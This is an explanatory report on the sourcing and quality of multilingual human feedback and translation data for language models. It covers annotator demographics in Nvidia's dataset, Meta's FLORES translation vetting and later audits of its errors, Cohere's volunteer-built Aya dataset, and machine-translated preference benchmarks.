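When asked for a folk tune in a simple text notation, the version trained on Scale AI's judgements followed its tune with a guide to the notation, an explanation of the tune, a list of software and tips on composing. The version trained on Translated's judgements wrote the tune and a short explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra material could help a beginner but concede that not every user would want it.

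A language model judges the answers on Arena Hard, so the English reward model's higher score may reflect better answers, the judge's bias toward long ones, or both. Even if length explains part of the gain, the comparison can't show whether Translated's annotators were better or worse. Differences in questions and languages could also have weakened the preference for length.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models that write a critique before giving a score. These models scored 75.1% on JudgeBench when trained on both vendors' data, compared with 73.4% when trained on Scale AI's data alone and 72.3% on Translated's alone. A more capable model may be better at learning which standards apply to which kind of question. But critique-writing models need more than a hundred times as much computing for each judgement, which makes them impractical for training a chatbot.

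None of these results is broken down by language, so a buyer cannot tell from them whether Translated's judgements improved a model's Korean or Polish.

### Thirteen languages, and annotators who can write English

Translated's subset follows the supply of prompts in ShareGPT, not the number of people who speak each language.

| Language | Share of multilingual pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Chinese | 30.2% |
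| Korean | 10.4% |
| French | 10.1% |
| Spanish | 10.1% |
| Japanese | 7.0% |
| German | 6.2% |
| Russian | 6.0% |
| Portuguese | 5.6% |
| Italian | 5.2% |
| Vietnamese | 2.4% |
| Dutch | 2.4% |
| Polish | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | 2.1% |

The dataset has about 2,400 pairs in Chinese and about 170 in Indonesian. Nvidia did not distinguish between Simplified and Traditional Chinese when it selected prompts, and its published breakdown doesn't separate Brazilian from European Portuguese. A reward model trained on the data may therefore blend preferences from different locales.

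More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, and the two vendors recruited in very different places. The United States accounted for 57.3% of the annotators for general questions and 58.9% of those for science, but 5.6% of those for the multilingual subset. Scale AI recruited many of its programmers in India (19.9%) and Egypt (15.4%).

Translated's largest group of annotators, 12.9%, was in mainland China, followed by South Korea with 7.1% and Taiwan with 6.0%. This is good evidence that it recruited many people where the languages are spoken, as a language service provider should be able to do. But Russia isn't in the list of countries, so the people who judged Russian must have lived elsewhere. They may speak excellent Russian but be less familiar with current prices, services or slang in Russia.

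Every annotator also had to write in English. For each pair of responses, they had to explain their preference in 10 to 50 words and the helpfulness of each response in 50 to 250 words, with no grammar or spelling mistakes. Even a task entirely in Vietnamese therefore required at least 110 words of English. Nvidia's researchers could then read the reasons without knowing the task's language and use them to train models that give feedback.

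The requirement suits a translation company, which already knows many people who read one language and write another. But Wang and colleagues mention only language fluency as a condition for joining, so it is unclear how many annotators were translators. The requirement also excludes people who speak only Korean or Indonesian, although they most need a chatbot that works well in their language. Scale AI's annotators did not need a second language, because they judged and wrote in the same one.

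Having to write in English may have affected what annotators wrote as well as who they were. Preference explanations averaged 144 characters in the multilingual subset and 223 to 247 in the others. The companion paper attributes a similar gap in the longer feedback to simpler prompts, which give annotators less to discuss. Writing in a second language could also make explanations shorter.

The guidelines assume that the user also knows English. If a model answers a Chinese prompt in Japanese, annotators should deduct four points from its clarity score, but only two if it answers in English, because "it is reasonable to assume the user is fluent in English". Suppose one response to a Chinese question is perfect except that it is in English, and another is in Chinese but answers only part of the question. The first response's clarity score drops from 5 to 3, and its helpfulness score should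 fall accordingly. If helpfulness also drops to 3, the two responses are about equal. That may seem fair to an annotator who reads both languages easily, but a user who reads only Chinese couldn't use the first response.

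## FLORES and Aya: languages with little commercial demand

Nvidia's dataset covers 13 languages besides English, but thousands of others have few customers who pay for translation. A language service provider has little reason to retain tested linguists for those languages, however many languages it advertises. AI developers have still hired professionals for them, recruited volunteers, or translated English data by machine. Professional and volunteer projects both run short of people who can check the work, and machine translation involves no native speakers.

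### How Meta bought translations into 200 languages

FLORES is a set of 3,001 English sentences that professionals translated for Meta so that researchers could test machine translation. The sentences come from a news site, a travel guide and children's books, all hosted by the organisation behind Wikipedia. The translators don't judge a model's output, so FLORES isn't human feedback. But Meta described how language service providers found and checked linguists in about 200 languages, and vendors of human feedback seldom describe how they do this.

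The first version covered 101 languages. According to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), Meta began with a trial in which competing companies translated the same 100 sentences and another company graded the translations. Meta kept the two best translation companies. For each language, one of them translated and edited the full text, and a separate company recorded errors by type and severity. A translation needed a score of 90 out of 100 to pass. Translations that scored lower went back to the translators with the reviewer's comments.

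Meta also ran automatic checks before any reviewer saw the text. The most common problem found was copying from public translation engines, which Meta had forbidden. The software scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for its similarity to an engine's output. If two engines covered the language, it flagged sentences that scored above 50 against one engine and more than 20 points lower against the other. If the software flagged more than a tenth of the sentences, the translation company had to translate again.

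*No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes the second version, which covers 204 languages. Reviewers were supposed to have a translation degree and at least five years' experience as translators. For many languages, hardly anyone qualified, so Meta also accepted people with a more general language degree, or with no degree but long commercial experience, for example more than ten years.

Meta also added a step at the start. Translators and reviewers first agreed on spelling, script and borrowed words. All the translators for a language then translated the same 200 sentences, and the reviewers commented on the translations. The translators could dispute the comments before going on to the full text. At the end, a reviewer marked a 20% sample, and the pass mark was still 90.

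| | First version | Second version (73 languages that used the new process) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Languages that needed retranslation | 45 | 10 |
| Average time for one language | 61 days | 119 days |
| Shortest time | 31 days | 70 days |
| Longest time | 89 days | 287 days |

Sicilian and Buginese, a language of Indonesia, were among the slowest. The companies often had to look for new translators and reviewers several times.

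Retranslation may have fallen because the first drafts were better. But a reviewer who has agreed to a spelling or a borrowed word is unlikely to mark it as an error later, so some of the fall may reflect only that agreement.

### What speakers found later

In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues had native speakers compare the translations with the English originals and correct them. FLORES has two public parts of about 1,000 sentences each, and Meta keeps a third part hidden.

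| Language | Sentences corrected in the first public part | Sentences corrected in the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Xitsonga | no figure | 8.2% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |

The Hausa translation rendered Planned Parenthood, the American health organisation, as a phrase meaning "planned parents". In Northern Sotho, a sentence about a caesarean birth described the baby as a patient as well. The isiZulu text used three different names for January.

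Much of the Hausa text read like machine translation. Abdulmumin and colleagues compared it with Google Translate's output and found few identical sentences, but several of the same wrong words. One would expect this if a translator had edited a machine's output just enough to get under Meta's similarity limit, but it isn't proof, since Google Translate may have changed in the meantime.

One part of the Hausa text is unlikely to have been nine times worse than the other. The corrected sentences in the second part needed about twice as many edits for their length, so the volunteers may have fixed only the worst sentences there. If so, 6.9% is too low, and some figures for the other languages could be too low as well.

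Speakers had found problems before this. *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) reports that a linguist who is a native speaker of Yorùbá found misspellings and wrong tone marks in the Yorùbá text. Users also complained on the project's website that four regional varieties of Arabic were nearly identical to Standard Arabic. For three of the four, Meta's suppliers had adapted the Standard Arabic text instead of translating from English. Reviewers checked a list of terms and at most a tenth of the sentences in each adapted text.

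In the most critical audit, *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), Taguchi, Mai and colleagues asked one native speaker of each of four languages to mark the first 50 sentences. Meta had never explained exactly how its suppliers calculated their score, so the researchers tried two formulas. The first gives a sentence 3 points if it is correct, 2 for a minor error, 1 for a major error and 0 for a critical error, then divides the total by the maximum. The second deducts 1, 5 or 10 points for each error and divides by the number of words.

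| Language | Correct sentences out of 50 | Critical errors | Score by sentence | Score by word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani (Iran) | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |

A 20-word sentence with one minor error scores 67 by the first formula and 95 by the second, so Asante Twi passes or fails depending on which is used. By the first formula, the isiZulu text that Abdulmumin and colleagues corrected would score about 93 if all its errors were minor and 86 if they were all major. Under the same assumptions, the first part of the Hausa text would score 79 or 58, failing either way.

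Jinghpaw fails on any reasonable measure, but the other results are less certain, partly because the 50 consecutive sentences come from only about 14 articles. The Japanese figures are also inconsistent. Of the 50 sentences, 34 count as correct and 25 contain untranslated text, so at least nine count as correct despite containing untranslated text.

Some of the translation problems come from the English text, which mentions things that even a better translator would have had difficulty putting into Jinghpaw. The Jinghpaw annotator knew of no accepted word for a pit stop in motor racing, or for spring as a season, since the region where people speak Jinghpaw doesn't have four seasons.

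A faulty test can also make a worse system look better. Taguchi and colleagues further trained Meta's own translation model on Jinghpaw stories and dictionary examples. For translation into English, its score fell from 13.95 to 5.41 on FLORES but rose from 16.66 to 23.49 on a set of everyday dialogues. The same linguist had collected the stories, the dictionary examples and the dialogues, so they may resemble one another. Even so, a developer who looked only at FLORES would have rejected the model that scored higher on the dialogues.

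### Why review fails in a small pool

Such texts passed because the reviewing was weak, not because the sample was too small. The sample was a fifth of 3,001 sentences, or about 600. If 20% of a translation's sentences contain errors, a random sample of that size will nearly always put the figure between 17% and 23%.

Suppose a translation contains 100 errors and a reviewer normally catches 80% of them, leaving 20. Now suppose the translator and the reviewer went to the same school, learned the same spelling and use the same English loanwords, so half of the errors look right to both of them. The reviewer catches 80% of the other 50, which is 40, and leaves 60. The text now has three times as many remaining errors, but it gets a better score because the reviewer reported half as many.

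Meta had the original translation company redo rejected work. Its researchers had also tried giving that work to a second company. They considered this less biased because, in a language with few translators, the same person might otherwise translate a text and then redo it. They saw almost no difference and chose the simpler arrangement. Hiring a separate company for the review doesn't guarantee different people, since two companies may recruit the same few freelancers.

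Later projects that added languages to FLORES had even fewer people. For Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024) reports that two translators each translated one part, then swapped and corrected each other's work. For Nko, a West African language, the translation software did not let translators edit finished translations. *Machine Translation for Nko* (2023) reports that the team was too small for this restriction, so it gave its two most experienced translators second accounts for editing.

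*Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) collected translations into Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy, from volunteers, most of them in their twenties. Older people are more likely to know the language, but the project didn't reach them. Only 102 samples were reviewed by a second person.

The same doubt applies to the audits. Taguchi and colleagues used one annotator for each language because they couldn't find others who were qualified. Their South Azerbaijani annotator marked spelling problems in 29 of the 50 sentences, often involving an invisible character that separates letters. Writers of the language differ on such spellings, so a second annotator might have accepted many of those sentences.

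Reviewers can be scarce even for a widely spoken language. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset for testing automatic measures of translation quality, had two native speakers review most of its languages but only one each for Sinhala, Lao and Vietnamese, although Vietnamese has tens of millions of speakers. The dataset is built on FLORES, and its description still calls the FLORES translations "carefully validated by multiple native speakers", years after speakers began to report errors in them.

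### Aya: 2,997 volunteers and 65 languages

In its Aya project, Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, tried to do without vendors. It spent a year organising volunteers to write and correct training examples in their own languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. The volunteers produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages, 31 of which have little other data.

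Most of Aya corresponds to the first step in training InstructGPT, in which people wrote good answers for the model to imitate. Each example consists of a prompt, such as a question in Igbo about how people celebrate the new yam festival, and an answer. Volunteers wrote 138,844 examples from scratch. The other 65,270 are edited versions of existing ones, including 7,757 that began as machine translations.

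After one Aya volunteer wrote an example, others who knew the language could rate it and edit the prompt or the answer, and further volunteers could then rate the edits. A new example earned two points on a public leaderboard, while rating an existing one earned one point and editing it could earn two more. Volunteers therefore had a reason to change acceptable sentences, unlike editors paid by the word.

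Halfway through, the organisers added the Aya Score, the average rating a volunteer's work had received from others. Volunteers then contributed more and wrote longer answers. Edited answers were on average 25% longer than the originals. Singh and colleagues treat the added length as an improvement, and longer examples did get somewhat better ratings (a correlation of 0.27). But the guidelines had told volunteers to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, so the ratings may partly reflect how well answers followed that instruction. A model trained on such examples will tend to write long answers even when the question doesn't need them.

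The checks depended on having several people in each language, which was often not the case. The median language had 15 contributors, and in 12 languages five or fewer people wrote everything. Zulu has about 15 million speakers in South Africa alone, but one person produced all of the Zulu examples. Another produced all of the Sindhi examples, so no second speaker edited either set.

The number of examples per language was just as uneven. Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, had the most with 14,597, while Kurdish had 79. The organisers dropped any language with fewer than 50. Malagasy would not rank first by commercial demand, and it probably owes its place more to a few committed people than to its number of speakers. Burmese started with 35 volunteers, but they withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar.

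Aya also had no entrance test. One volunteer made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic but misunderstood the format, using a piece of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer. Meta's qualification test for MENLO annotators would probably have caught this on the first day.

### What the volunteers gained and gave up

Aya's volunteers chose what to write about. The volunteer who led the Telugu group made sure to include as many poems as possible in a traditional form called the Sathakam, which chatbots handled badly. Several people sat down with their grandparents to contribute.

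The volunteers can also use the dataset themselves, because Cohere released it under a licence that lets anyone use it, including for profit. The leader of the Malagasy group planned to use it to build voice apps for people who can't read. Unbabel's editors, by contrast, gave the company a permanent licence to their corrections and got no dataset in return. But Cohere's open licence also lets Cohere and its competitors train commercial products on the volunteers' work without paying them.

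The volunteers were unpaid. The organisers sent gifts to the most committed, but not to those in Somalia, Yemen or Palestine. No carrier they tried would deliver to Somalia or Yemen, and posting one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

Paying everyone might not have been very expensive. If each example took five minutes, which is a guess, the volunteers gave about 17,000 hours. At $12 an hour, the median that Mechanical Turk workers said they would accept, that comes to about $204,000 before a vendor's costs and profit. Good Yorùbá answers of several paragraphs would take much longer than five minutes. Still, the sum is small for a developer, which suggests that finding and organising the people is harder than paying them.

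A paid project can also set a quota of 2,000 examples in Kurdish and keep recruiting until it has them. Aya set no quotas, and its volunteers were active on an average of only five days each. Even with a budget, though, Meta's suppliers needed 287 days for their slowest languages.

### Translating English preferences by machine

Aya produced few preference judgements. Developers who wanted such judgements in languages other than English usually translated English ones. This is cheap because the prompt, both responses and the annotator's choice already exist, so software only has to translate the text.

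Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that earlier models trained on translated preferences did worse than multilingual models with no preference training. They suspected two causes. One is that translated text is often stiff or too literal, and the model learns to imitate it. The other is a loss of variety. If a developer translates 50,000 English comparisons into 22 languages, it has 1.15 million comparisons, counting the originals, but only 50,000 different ones, all based on what English-speaking users asked.

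Dang and colleagues tried to use the stiffness of translated text to train a better chatbot. They translated about 50,000 prompts into 22 languages with a model from Meta's No Language Left Behind project. One Cohere model answered in English, and software translated its answer. A second Cohere model, built for many languages, answered directly in the user's language. A reward model rated the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so training on these pairs pushed the chatbot away from translated-sounding text. The second model was also better at languages generally, so the 91% doesn't isolate the effect of translation.

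Adding languages to the training data helped. The researchers trained one chatbot on English comparisons only and another on the same number spread over five languages, then tested both in the 18 languages that this training had not included. The English-only chatbot beat the original in up to 46.3% of tests, and the five-language chatbot in up to 54.9%. The reward model supplied the training preferences and GPT-4 Turbo judged the tests, so neither stage used human judgments.

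Translation errors also affect tests of reward models. For *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate about 2,900 English test items into 23 languages. Each item has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They removed items that make sense only in English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon". On average, standard reward models chose the preferred response less often in the other languages than in English, with a drop of more than eight percentage points. For language models that acted as judges, the drop was about three points.

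Part of that loss came from the translations. Replacing Google Translate with Meta's weaker translation model lowered scores by another one to three points. A low score in Hindi could therefore mean that the reward model handles Hindi poorly or that the Hindi in the test is poor.

Newer models have nearly closed this gap. GPT-4 Turbo had the best score in the 2024 tests, at 83.5%. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose correctly 86.6% of the time on the same translated items and 88.8% in English, a difference no larger than the effect of using a better translator.

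### A translated judgement is still an English speaker's

A high score on translated items means a reward model picks the same answer in Hindi or Korean that somebody chose in English. That is good enough for a sum or a computer program, because the right answer doesn't depend on the language. Gureja and colleagues found the smallest drops in performance on reasoning questions.

Preference labels collected in English aren't reliable in other languages when the choice depends on tone, manners or risk. Suppose a user wants an email asking a manager for a day off, and 80% of English-speaking annotators prefer a casual version to a formal one. If both emails are translated into Korean and keep their English labels, a reward model trained on such pairs would score the casual email about 1.4 points higher than the formal one. If only 30% of Korean annotators would have chosen the casual email,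 a model trained on their judgements would score it about 0.8 points lower. A better translation would make both emails read more naturally, but the labels would still favour the casual one.

Gureja and colleagues came across this problem when they asked native speakers to judge a sample of items. The speakers agreed with the English labels 80% of the time in Spanish, 84% in Hindi and 87% in Indonesian. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after the researchers cleaned up the data, which included removing bad translations and talking to the annotators. In most disagreements, an annotator had preferred a helpful answer labeled harmful in the benchmark to a refusal labeled safe. The researchers counted these as annotation errors and settled the labels according to what that part of the test was meant to measure.

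That is reasonable for a test with a fixed rule about safety. But one of their Indonesian examples is a request for help making a tea from valerian root or kava to ease anxiety. One response gives general guidance and the other declines, and they list it as a case where an Indonesian speaker's choice differed from the English label. People in Jakarta and California might reasonably disagree about whether to explain a herbal remedy, and Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test cultural preferences of this kind.

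More recent work covers more languages but adds few judgements from native speakers. Anugraha and colleagues trained reward models for 72 languages on 100,000 examples from existing datasets. GPT-4.1 wrote any missing marking criteria in English and translated them, and another model generated the reasoning behind each judgement. The reward models still performed best when they received instructions and reasoned in English. Twenty people separately checked the models' reasoning in 12 languages, an average of fewer than two people per language.

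The researchers' sources included Nvidia's dataset, which contains choices made by Translated's annotators. To compare languages fairly, the researchers kept an example only if the model reached the recorded answer with everything in English, with the criteria translated, and with both the criteria and the reasoning in the other language. This filter removes many mistakes, but it would also remove a Korean annotator's choice that the model could reproduce when it reasoned in Korean but not in English.
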